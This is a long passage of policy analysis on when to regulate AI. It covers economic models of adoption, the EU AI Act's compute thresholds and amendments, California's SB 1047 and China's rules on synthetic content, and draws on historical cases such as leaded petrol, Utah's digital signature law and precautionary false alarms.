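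Guerreiro and colleagues also ask whether taxes could work as well as a limit on the number of users. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to be careful, but an optimistic developer would expect to pay little and release its system too widely. A tax charged in advance could correct for this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would exaggerate their worries to pay less. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

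### Why the models disagree

| Model | How people discover harm | Can they reverse adoption? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes | Only in some sectors | Adopt gradually, starting where damage would be smallest |
| Gans | Wider use | Yes | Adopt fully unless harm is quite likely |
| Gans | Wider use | No | Slow down if optimistic; perhaps allow limited use if pessimistic |
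| Guerreiro and colleagues | Use by a limited group | Yes | If very uncertain, test first, then approve or withdraw |

To find the source of the disagreement, Gans added learning in the lab to his own model. If society could reverse adoption, the prospect of learning didn't change how fast it should adopt, because the information would arrive anyway and society could act on it then. If adoption was irreversible, the prospect of learning delayed it when the planner was optimistic. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly therefore requires both that people can learn about the technology without using it and that they may be unable to give it up. Gans's case for going faster requires that people can't learn without using the technology, and it is strongest if they can give it up.

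Neither assumption about learning fits every harm from AI. Gans suggests that lab learning works best for products that behave in use much as they did in testing, such as medicines and building materials. It works less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A short trial might show that chatbots make it harder for schools to assess pupils, but miss the benefit of the personal teaching they provide over several years. A trial of a social media algorithm might miss harm that appears only once many people use it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as other harms that are hard to assess without real use.

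Other dangers are easier to look for in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues point to red-teaming, in which a developer hires experts to probe a system for weaknesses. If these experts can find out whether a model would help a criminal break into a computer network, there is little reason to wait for actual break-ins to learn this. The best time to regulate may therefore differ between two harms from the same model. Regulators can demand evidence about network break-ins before release, but they may have to allow some use and watch closely to learn how the model affects schools.

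Economists also disagree about whether to restrict a technology in advance or make developers pay for harm afterwards. In a separate paper on how regulation affects the direction of innovation, Gans finds that liability and other rules applied after the fact do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability can work well if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two largely agree. It works badly if developers are too optimistic, if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, or if the damage exceeds what a developer can pay.

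Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) model a regulator who doesn't know how firms learn, and recommend a sandbox in which the limit on use changes over time. Lian and Schaab (2026) include competition between countries, which changes each government's incentive to regulate. This competition matters for any argument about waiting, because a country that holds a technology back may learn about its harms from countries that don't, or may lose business to them.

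*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* judges every outcome by the regulator's beliefs about risk, so its case for testing holds only if those beliefs are sound. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, compulsory testing may needlessly hold back a useful product. The paper also names regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to suit themselves, as a significant risk but leaves it out of the model.

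All three models are also poorly suited to a disaster that a few users could cause. In each, harm grows in proportion to how widely people use the technology, so a small trial can do little damage. That seems reasonable for misinformation or cheating in schools, but if one person could use an AI model to cause enormous damage, a trial with a thousand users might be almost as dangerous as a full release. Learning by doing would then reveal the harm only after it had happened, which is the irreversible loss H in the worked example. Acemoglu and Lensman add that society is risk-neutral in their model, and that a 2023 model by the economist Charles Jones shows how much the answer can change once people care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about an equally large gain.

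## Do early rules get stuck when the technology changes?

The case for waiting depends partly on how likely a needless rule is to survive. In the worked example, that chance had to exceed about 29 per cent for waiting to be the better choice, even if the legislature could certainly regulate later. Critics of early AI law think the real chance is high because legislators write rules for a technology's current form, which then changes. The European Union's AI Act is a good test of this view because AI changed substantially at least twice while officials were writing the Act and putting it into effect.

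### The AI Act and two changes in AI

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and put few on the rest. This suited single-purpose software but fit general-purpose models badly, because they have no fixed list of uses to sort.

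OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were still amending the proposed AI Act. In December 2023 they agreed to add a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents, for the models most likely to cause widespread harm. They chose to identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Article 51*, published online by the official AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

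The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Six weeks later OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Models like this gain ability from inference compute, the computation a model uses each time someone runs it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that needs 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, in one that reasons for longer or compares many attempts. The paper also finds that the AI Act attaches no obligation to inference compute. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

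The threshold can also catch too many models. As training runs grow, ordinary models pass a threshold that only the most capable ones reached in 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a proposal to raise it to 10^26. That would spare the ordinary models but exempt more of the models whose ability comes from inference compute, so no single training-compute threshold can correct both errors.

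The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein-design model whose training took about 10^24 operations. But designation requires officials to judge each case, while the threshold gives a definite answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) therefore predicts that the threshold will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests.

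### What the EU repaired

The quickest fixes came in documents with little legal force. Work on a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models began in autumn 2024, and the code was published on 10 July 2025 (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, 2025). It mentions inference compute as one possible trigger for new tests, so it takes some account of reasoning models. But its safety chapter covers only models that the Act already classes as posing systemic risk, so it can't cover a model that the threshold misses.

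Eight days later, the European Commission (2025) published non-binding guidelines, with an annex on how to count training compute. The guidelines also set the threshold for counting a model as general-purpose at 10^23 operations, about three months after a draft had suggested 10^22. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) takes this change as a sign that the Commission expects such criteria to evolve.

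The 10^25 threshold is part of the statute, but Article 51 requires the Commission to change it by delegated act when technological developments make this necessary. A delegated act lets the Commission amend details of a law without a new legislative vote, although Parliament or the Council can object. In October 2025, Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed regular reviews of the threshold in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists such a review among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

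The largest repair was the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply six days later. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

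The EU postponed these rules because its own institutions had fallen behind the Act's timetable, a problem it would have faced even if AI had not changed since 2021. The recitals of the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. In May 2023, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to work out how companies could comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

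The Omnibus did respond to new technology in one place. Within two years of the Act's entry into force, Parliament and the Council used it to ban AI systems for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems for making child sexual abuse material. The recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps since the original Act as a reason.

In the legal critique *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only gained time. Besides moving dates, the Omnibus weakened a duty on companies to train their staff about AI and narrowed the definition of a safety component so that software for convenience or performance would not become high-risk by accident. But most of the high-risk duties survive, and companies will face them in 2027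 and 2028 unless legislators act again.

Postponing the duties also has a lasting effect, because the Act exempts a high-risk system if the first unit of that type reached the market before the duties apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in 2027 may therefore stay exempt for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start.

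### SB 1047 and China's rules on synthetic content

California came close to enacting its own compute threshold when its legislature approved SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. Newsom wanted rules that could adapt to a technology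 still at an early stage, but he agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom was therefore asking for attention to how AI is used. The EU had also started with uses, before ChatGPT's release led it to regulate models as well. A law about uses can miss a dangerous model that nobody has yet put to a regulated use, while a small model used in a hospital can fall outside a law about large ones. Nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have got stuck, but it would have let a state board revise its compute threshold from 2027. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law based mainly on transparency. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, but it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and requires an annual review of its definitions.

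*"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) describes China's rules on "deep synthesis", which required providers to label artificial content so that it would not deceive people. The Cyberspace Administration of China released the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. New measures on "generative AI" took effect on 15 August 2023. Neuillé calls this a striking example of rapid obsolescence, in which even the terminology went out of date.

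The 2022 rules became only partly outdated. They already covered software that generates text and holds conversations, and the 2023 measures require providers to label images and video according to them. Their name dated quickly, but the labelling duty remained useful, and the government filled the gaps in under nine months. It could move quickly partly because government agencies issued both sets of rules without needing a vote in the legislature. Without that vote, agencies can both impose and correct bad rules faster.

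### Leicht's "moving target"

*A Moving Target*, a July 2025 essay by Leicht, makes the fullest case against early law. The US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht welcomed the vote because governments might need to act urgently at any point, but thought the debate had neglected when it is too early to regulate. The essay compares AI policy to the British guns at Singapore in the Second World War, which were ready for an attack from the sea when the Japanese army came overland from the north.

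Leicht's main evidence is the AI Act. Lawmakers first designed it for deployed systems, but general-purpose models then became dominant. Lawmakers responded by adding a training-compute threshold and duties that developers must meet before release, but developers then turned to inference compute and began releasing models in frequent updates. Leicht adds that the models of 2025 would have been hard to classify under SB 1047's threshold.

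According to this argument, legislators would need to know how AI is likely to develop. In 2025 the likely path was AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, with heavy use of reinforcement learning and inference compute. If that continued, agents might replace workers in one sector after another, starting where data is plentiful and results are easy to check. Records of how people do their jobs would become valuable, so legislators might need rules for buying and selling them. A definition of a powerful system would also have to include inference compute. These conclusions all depend on the current technical paradigm, the dominant way of building and using AI, and another paradigm might call for different rules.

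Leicht thinks legislators can learn little about the next paradigm from where companies put their computing power, the most visible early sign, because the best chips are good at almost everything. A cluster that trains a large model this month can run reasoning models next month, and its owner can rent out parts of it for other purposes. Nobody could have foreseen the move to reasoning models from public information about chips. Published research isn't a reliable sign either, because some ideas take years to become important and others become public only after a company has turned them into a product.

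The alternative is to wait for effects, such as lost jobs, economic growth or harm. These are easier to observe, but they can guide policy only if change is gradual enough for governments to respond. Leicht points to the sudden gains in usefulness when developers trained models to follow instructions, and again when they let models think for longer. A similar jump in a widely used technology could have large consequences before they appeared in any statistics. Even without a new paradigm, a small improvement might be enough for a system to greatly speed up AI research. Policy would matter most during these unstable periods.

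Leicht considers two ways around this problem. One is to pass laws that suit any paradigm, such as protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and outside testing. Leicht supports these, partly because they would help show which paradigm is emerging, but thinks they are too small for the problem. Even legal liability, which sounds general, works better for ordinary products than for agents whose actions nobody clearly controls. The other is to pass conditional rules, but Leicht thinks these fail because measurement is poor and they have little political appeal. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively, but doesn't endorse a moratorium.

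The argument is convincing for rules that depend on a technique, as the EU threshold does, but weaker for rules that name a harm or a use. The ban on nudification systems applies however developers build them, and a biased recruitment tool can hurt applicants whether it uses a general-purpose model or a simple formula. The recruitment parts of the 2021 proposal still made sense after ChatGPT, even though the proposal as a whole had become incomplete.

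Leicht's point about early signs also applies mostly to public information. In November 2023, weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which some researchers there thought might be a breakthrough in reasoning. The report was too vague to support a rule, but an official with the right to question the company could have learned more. And if effects appear too late to guide policy, waiting for a paradigm to settle is dangerous too. Leicht has in effect restated the Collingridge dilemma for AI, and the essay gives no reason to think that legislating later would be safer.

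### An older case: Utah's digital signatures

In 1995, Utah tried to prepare the law for electronic commerce. Its Digital Signature Act, the first of its kind, gave a digital signature the same legal force as one in ink, as long as the signer used a particular system. The signer held a secret cryptographic key, and anyone could check the signature with a matching public key. A licensed company, called a certification authority, vouched that the public key belonged to the signer.

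Utah licensed its first certification authority only in 1997, and few people used the system. Online shoppers preferred to type in a card number, and companies accepted a click on a button. People also had reason to avoid the system because, under the Act, a signer who was careless with the key could be responsible for what a thief signed. In 2000 Congress passed a law recognising electronic signatures of any kind, and Utah adopted a similar one. Utah repealed the 1995 Act in 2006.

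Utah's statute is an example of rule lock-in, because it outlasted the expectations behind it. It did little damage in Utah, since other kinds of signature remained valid and nobody had to use the licensed system. It may have done more damage elsewhere, because other governments, including Washington State and Malaysia, passed laws on the same model.

### When an obsolete rule does harm

One way to judge an outdated rule is to ask what people would do differently without it. If Utah had repealed its Act in 1999, almost nobody would have noticed. But states had to meet the ozone requirements in the Clean Air Act, so those requirements led to litigation when the standard changed. An outdated rule is usually harmless if it offers people an option, but one that requires or forbids something can keep burdening people or block something useful.

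By this test, the EU threshold probably does some harm, but it is still useful. It makes the developers of ordinary models just above 10^25 do some risk assessments they could otherwise skip. Leading developers train models well above that level, so the chapter still covers the companies that legislators had most in mind. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce the chapter since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

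Measured costs are hard to find. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This is a forecast, and nobody can measure the full cost of duties that don't apply until December 2027. The Omnibus recitals call the burden "heavier than expected" but give no figure. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show that the rules came too early, because well-designed rules cost money too. To show that, a critic would have to identify spending that protects nobody, or useful products that companies withheld because of a requirement that no longer made sense.

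The comparison also has to include the older law that still applies to AI when legislators pass nothing new. The people who made that law knew even less about AI than today's legislators do. After the veto of SB 1047, for example, Californians could still sue a careless AI developer for negligence. Old law sometimes adapts well. In 1869, a New Hampshire court held that a telegram could count as a signed document, comparing the telegraph wire to a very long pen. But old law can also block a new technology. In March 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority used general privacy law to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT there, and the service returned about a month later.

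### How often do corrections come?

| Rule | What went wrong | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act proposal based on uses | ChatGPT appeared, November 2022 | Chapter on models agreed, December 2023 | 12 months |
| AI Act duties for models | Reasoning models appeared, September 2024 | Code of Practice, July 2025 (partial) | 10 months |
| AI Act training threshold | Reasoning models appeared, September 2024 | None by July 2026 | At least 22 months |
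| AI Act high-risk duties | Standards bodies missed deadline, April 2025 | Postponement, July 2026 | 15 months |
| China's deep synthesis rules | ChatGPT appeared, November 2022 | New measures, August 2023 | Under 9 months |
| Utah's digital signature law | Few people used it | Broader law in 2000, repeal in 2006 | 5 and 11 years after passage |

Lawmakers made some corrections in five of these six cases. This supports Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's argument in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review) that it is a fallacy to think governments have only one chance to regulate AI. They also warn that agreement is hard to reach and institutions tend to prefer stability, so rules often persist even when the evidence is against them.

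The table can't supply a probability for the worked example. Writers discuss these laws because something visibly went wrong, so the list leaves out early rules that worked and obscure ones that nobody has revisited. Several corrections also came at an unusually easy time. Lawmakers added the chapter on models before the bill had passed, and the Omnibus changed high-risk duties before they applied, when few companies could have built a business that depended on them.

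Most of the corrections added or postponed something. Only Utah repealed its rule, and by then hardly anyone cared about it. So there is little evidence on the question the worked example depends on, which is whether legislatures can repeal an unnecessary rule that still matters. The EU threshold is the closest case among the AI rules. The Commission could legally have changed it at any time, but it would have had to decide whether the number was too high or too low.

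## Does control slip away once a technology is widely used?

The cases of early AI law are evidence about one of the two probabilities in the worked example, the chance that a needless rule survives. The other is the chance that a technology becomes too entrenched for a legislature to pass a necessary rule. Governments have controlled many technologies late, but there are far fewer that they never managed to control.

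### How a technology becomes entrenched

A rule costs more once companies have invested in the equipment it would replace. Suppose a dirty power plant costs $60 million a year to finance and does $20 million a year of damage to people's health. A clean plant costs $70 million a year to finance, and either plant costs $40 million a year to run. Before anyone builds either, a rule requiring the clean plant costs $10 million a year and prevents $20 million of damage. Once the dirty plant exists, its owner still has to pay the $60 million a year after closing it, so closing it saves only the running cost. Switching then costs $70 million a year and still prevents only $20 million of damage. When the dirty plant wears out, the extra cost of a clean one falls back to $10 million. Governments can therefore often avoid the higher cost by applying a rule only to new equipment, if it is acceptable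 for the harm to continue until the old equipment wears out.

Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, trap individuals more than governments. Someone who leaves a social network alone loses touch with friends, even if all of them would be happier elsewhere. A law can move everyone at once. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single morning, which no driver could have done alone. The change was possible but expensive, and it took four years of preparation, with new signs, junctions and buses.

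Other systems also come to depend on a technology in ways nobody planned. The US military built the GPS satellites for navigation, and banks, power grids and phone networks later used the signals to synchronise their clocks. They didn't need a regulator's permission, so no regulator has a full list of what would fail without the signals. This kind of dependence makes change disruptive and the disruption hard to estimate, which gives officials another reason to hesitate.

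Organised interests form because the gains and losses fall on different people. Parson writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and widely shared. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) says much the same about regulation: prevention has visible costs that fall on known parties, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. A company that faces a new rule knows what it will lose and can hire lobbyists, while most of the people the rule would protect don't know that it would protect them.

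Uncertainty helps these interests. Parson cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued in 1993 that when nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours the more optimistic estimate. Governments then allow too much fishing, even where the law requires them to conserve stocks.

Finally, states compete for innovation, and Chesterman (2026) warns in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a government that regulates too quickly may drive it to more permissive countries. Chesterman's example is the US restrictions on stem-cell research from 2001. If the harm also crosses borders, a country that acts alone bears the burden of the rule and still suffers some of the harm. Competition has long been an argument against safety rules. According to *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026), steam-age industrialists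 said that rapid innovation made rules obsolete, and boilers kept exploding frequently into the early 1900s.

### Which risks have governments managed well?

Whether these forces prevent control seems to depend on the kind of risk. Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, mostly in the United States, and described three groups of risks that governments had managed fairly well and three that they had struggled with.

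Governments did well, though they usually acted late, when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, such as by releasing a known pollutant. People who wanted controls often lost the first dispute or two, but their case then grew stronger. As an activity grew, it became harder to claim that its pollution was too small to matter, and as engineers worked on the problem, it became harder to claim that a solution was unaffordable. So the growth that entrenches a technology can also strengthen the case for controlling it. Parson adds that late control counts as success only if the environment can still recover once the controls are in place.

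Nuclear power and civil aviation have precaution built in. Experts can't fully predict how these complex systems will fail, but a small number of competent organisations run them, engineers can add several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. Parson considers nuclear power a success by this standard, although Collingridge treated it as a leading example of his dilemma. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island has a projected death toll of zero. Radiation from the 2011 Fukushima accident is expected to kill almost no one among the public, although the evacuation killed about fifty people. Chernobyl was much worse, with about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 from cancer. Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and the theft of material for weapons remain unsolved problems.

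The remaining group of successes concerns risks from scientific research. In the 1970s some biologists feared that the first DNA-splicing experiments might release a dangerous organism. Physicists later discussed whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. Nobody could calculate these risks with confidence, but control was easy because few laboratories could do the work and governments funded most of it. The biologists paused their experiments, agreed on safety rules and then resumed. Parson admits that such cases may show good management or merely good luck.

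Governments had more difficulty when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm, as with smog, acid rain and the ozone layer. By then the products responsible were widely used, and their makers added to genuine scientific uncertainty by encouraging doubt. Governments also struggled when the harm depended on how people responded to a technology. Smartphones, for instance, can distract drivers and change how teenagers treat one another. Controlling such harms may mean policing the behaviour of millions of people, which is harder than inspecting a factory and intrudes more on their freedom.

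Parson puts AI in the last difficult group, together with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. These technologies are loosely defined, and each name covers many different activities. A law that relies on such a name may catch harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, and developers can avoid it by making small changes, as scientists did with clumsy bans on cloning and stem-cell research.

Parson wrote before ChatGPT existed, and parts of AI now look more like nuclear power. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing facilities, and Chesterman notes that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. A regulator would have few sites to inspect. But people also broadly agreed that strict safety was necessary for nuclear power, and there is no such agreement about AI yet. Most uses of AI after its release still fit Parson's description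 of a technology that is hard to define and whose effects depend on how people respond.

### A worked case: leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a useful test of control because experts warned clearly about it at the start and it then spread almost everywhere. In the early 1920s, the General Motors chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead prevented engine knock, the premature ignition of fuel. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

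In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days of one another. The Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead (1959) records that companies suspended sales on 5 May 1925 and that the Surgeon General held a conference on the danger on 20 May. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded fuel "before the public and the government awakens to the situation".

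Control was probably easier then than it would ever be again. The fuel had been on sale for little more than two years, and sales had already stopped. Petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol was an alternative that also prevented knock. Midgley had driven a car on it to an engineers' meeting in 1921, although he thought that making enough alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. Yet the conference lasted less than seven hours and hardly touched on alternatives.

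A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, but warned that harm might appear after longer and wider use, and asked the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did. General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, paid for all studies of it over the next forty years, according to Needleman and Gee.

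The Collingridge dilemma assumes that people learn about a technology's harms as it spreads, but for several decades the spread of leaded gasoline made its harms harder to detect. The toxicologist Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded, compared workers who handled the lead additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and therefore harmless at such levels. When critics objected, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors had before industry. Kehoe's comparison groups had all been exposed to lead pollution, and as the pollution spread, it became harder to find unexposed people to compare them with.

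By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead, yet American regulators brought it under control in about ten years. To meet the exhaust limits in the 1970 Clean Air Act, General Motors decided to fit new cars with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. The company had helped create leaded petrol, but it had sold the additive maker Ethyl in 1962 and now needed unleaded fuel. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but an appeals court upheld the order in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in US petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent.

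The industry fought hard. A 1973 newspaper advertisement compared removing lead to pouring away a million barrels of oil a day, while the agency estimated the loss at 30,000. Needleman, who studied lead's effects on children's intelligence, recalled a DuPont employee telling him that the company wouldn't spend $100 million to find a safer additive because it expected petrol sales to level off. But the industry had split, and the agency could let leaded fuel decline as drivers replaced their cars, without having to scrap existing ones.

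Other countries took much longer. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. UNEP cites an estimate that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Even if the true number is much lower, the delay caused many early deaths, and much of the lead is still in the soil.

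Control came faster with CFCs, chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators, which Midgley also developed. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that every country has since ratified it. Rivalry between states didn't prevent an agreement, even though CFCs were a global industry. But recovery takes much longer. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* gives the expected dates for ozone to return to 1980 levels as 2066 over Antarctica, nearly eighty years after the treaty, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

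These cases suggest that control usually comes eventually, so the worked example exaggerates by treating failure as permanent. But delay is costly too. In the example, a harmful technology costs $40 billion in the second period if it is unregulated and $10 billion if it is regulated. If the legislature passes the rule halfway through the period, the cost is $25 billion, the same as the expected cost when there is a 50 per cent chance that the rule never passes. A legislature that is certain to pass the rule after a long fight may therefore have as much reason to act early as one that might fail.

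The case of leaded gasoline also shows that entrenchment only partly explains delays in regulation. American officials could have stopped the fuel's use in 1925, when hardly anything depended on it, but they accepted thin evidence that it was safe and failed to collect more. Much of the fifty-year delay happened because officials didn't know about the harm or didn't try to find out.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

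The European Environment Agency collected many cases like these in two volumes, published in 2001 and 2013. The first covers fourteen hazards and dates the earliest clear warnings to 1896 for radiation and 1898 for asbestos. In most of the cases in both volumes, the agency found that someone had warned of the danger but nobody had taken preventive action, which it calls a "false negative". But five cases in the second volume show the benefits of responding quickly, according to a summary by PreventionWeb, a UN-backed website on disaster risk.

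The editors chose most of these cases because the harm turned out to be real. The volumes are therefore good evidence of how governments miss warnings, but they don't show how often warnings are right, because they leave out an unknown number of equally alarming claims that came to nothing. For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and received none they thought suitable.

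Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. Only 4 of the 88 met this test. The full list breaks down as follows.

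| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on using radiation to kill germs in food, a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and food irradiation cases involved restricting a product or technology.

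The figure of 4 in 88 is the share of critics' examples that met a strict definition of a false alarm, not the error rate among precautionary rules in general. Nobody knows that rate, because nobody has a full list of the rules. The figure also depends on how one counts unresolved cases. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or genuine false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm.

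The strict definition also excludes some harmful errors. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, some British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. Large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a regulatory false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but their result is therefore weak evidence about exaggerated fear in general.

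Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, challenged the classifications. He was responding to *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which had presented the same 88 cases. According to Cox, Hansen and colleagues called risks real without proof of harm, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts or statistical associations as causes. Such methods could hide false alarms by labelling nonexistent risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but think the number of genuine false alarms would still be small.

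They also suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly, though their own examples are mixed. Officials stopped the swine flu programme within months, after vaccinating 40 million people. But mistaken restrictions can last as long as mistaken permissions. Congress kept the saccharin label from 1977 until 2000, and US regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation between the late 1960s and the early 1980s.

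### The costs of too much caution

False alarms are also harder to discover than missed warnings. Doctors may eventually notice the victims of a dangerous product that goes on sale, but when a government blocks a useful product, nobody can identify a particular person it would have saved.

Drug approval is the best-studied example. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. The law's effect was probably smaller, since the number had begun to fall before 1962. There was also a strong case for caution. Frances Kelsey, a US official, had just refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe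 birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Strict approval had spared many American families, but the harm it did to patients waiting for treatments attracted less attention.

Nuclear power raises the same problem on a larger scale. Parson compares nuclear power with coal, whose air pollution killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010. Even if the United States replaced all its coal plants with Soviet-style reactors and had three Chernobyls a year, fewer people would die. The comparison counts only deaths, not the towns people had to abandon. If fear of accidents led countries to burn coal instead, it probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

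It is less clear how much of nuclear power's decline came from excessive caution. Hansen and Tickner note that US electricity companies were already abandoning reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1974 they had 191 plants planned or under construction. Fourteen months later they had postponed 122 and cancelled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand was growing slowly. Caution is easier to blame in Germany, where the government decided after Fukushima to close reactors that were still working. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that the extra air pollution from burning more coal instead was killing about 1,100 people a year.

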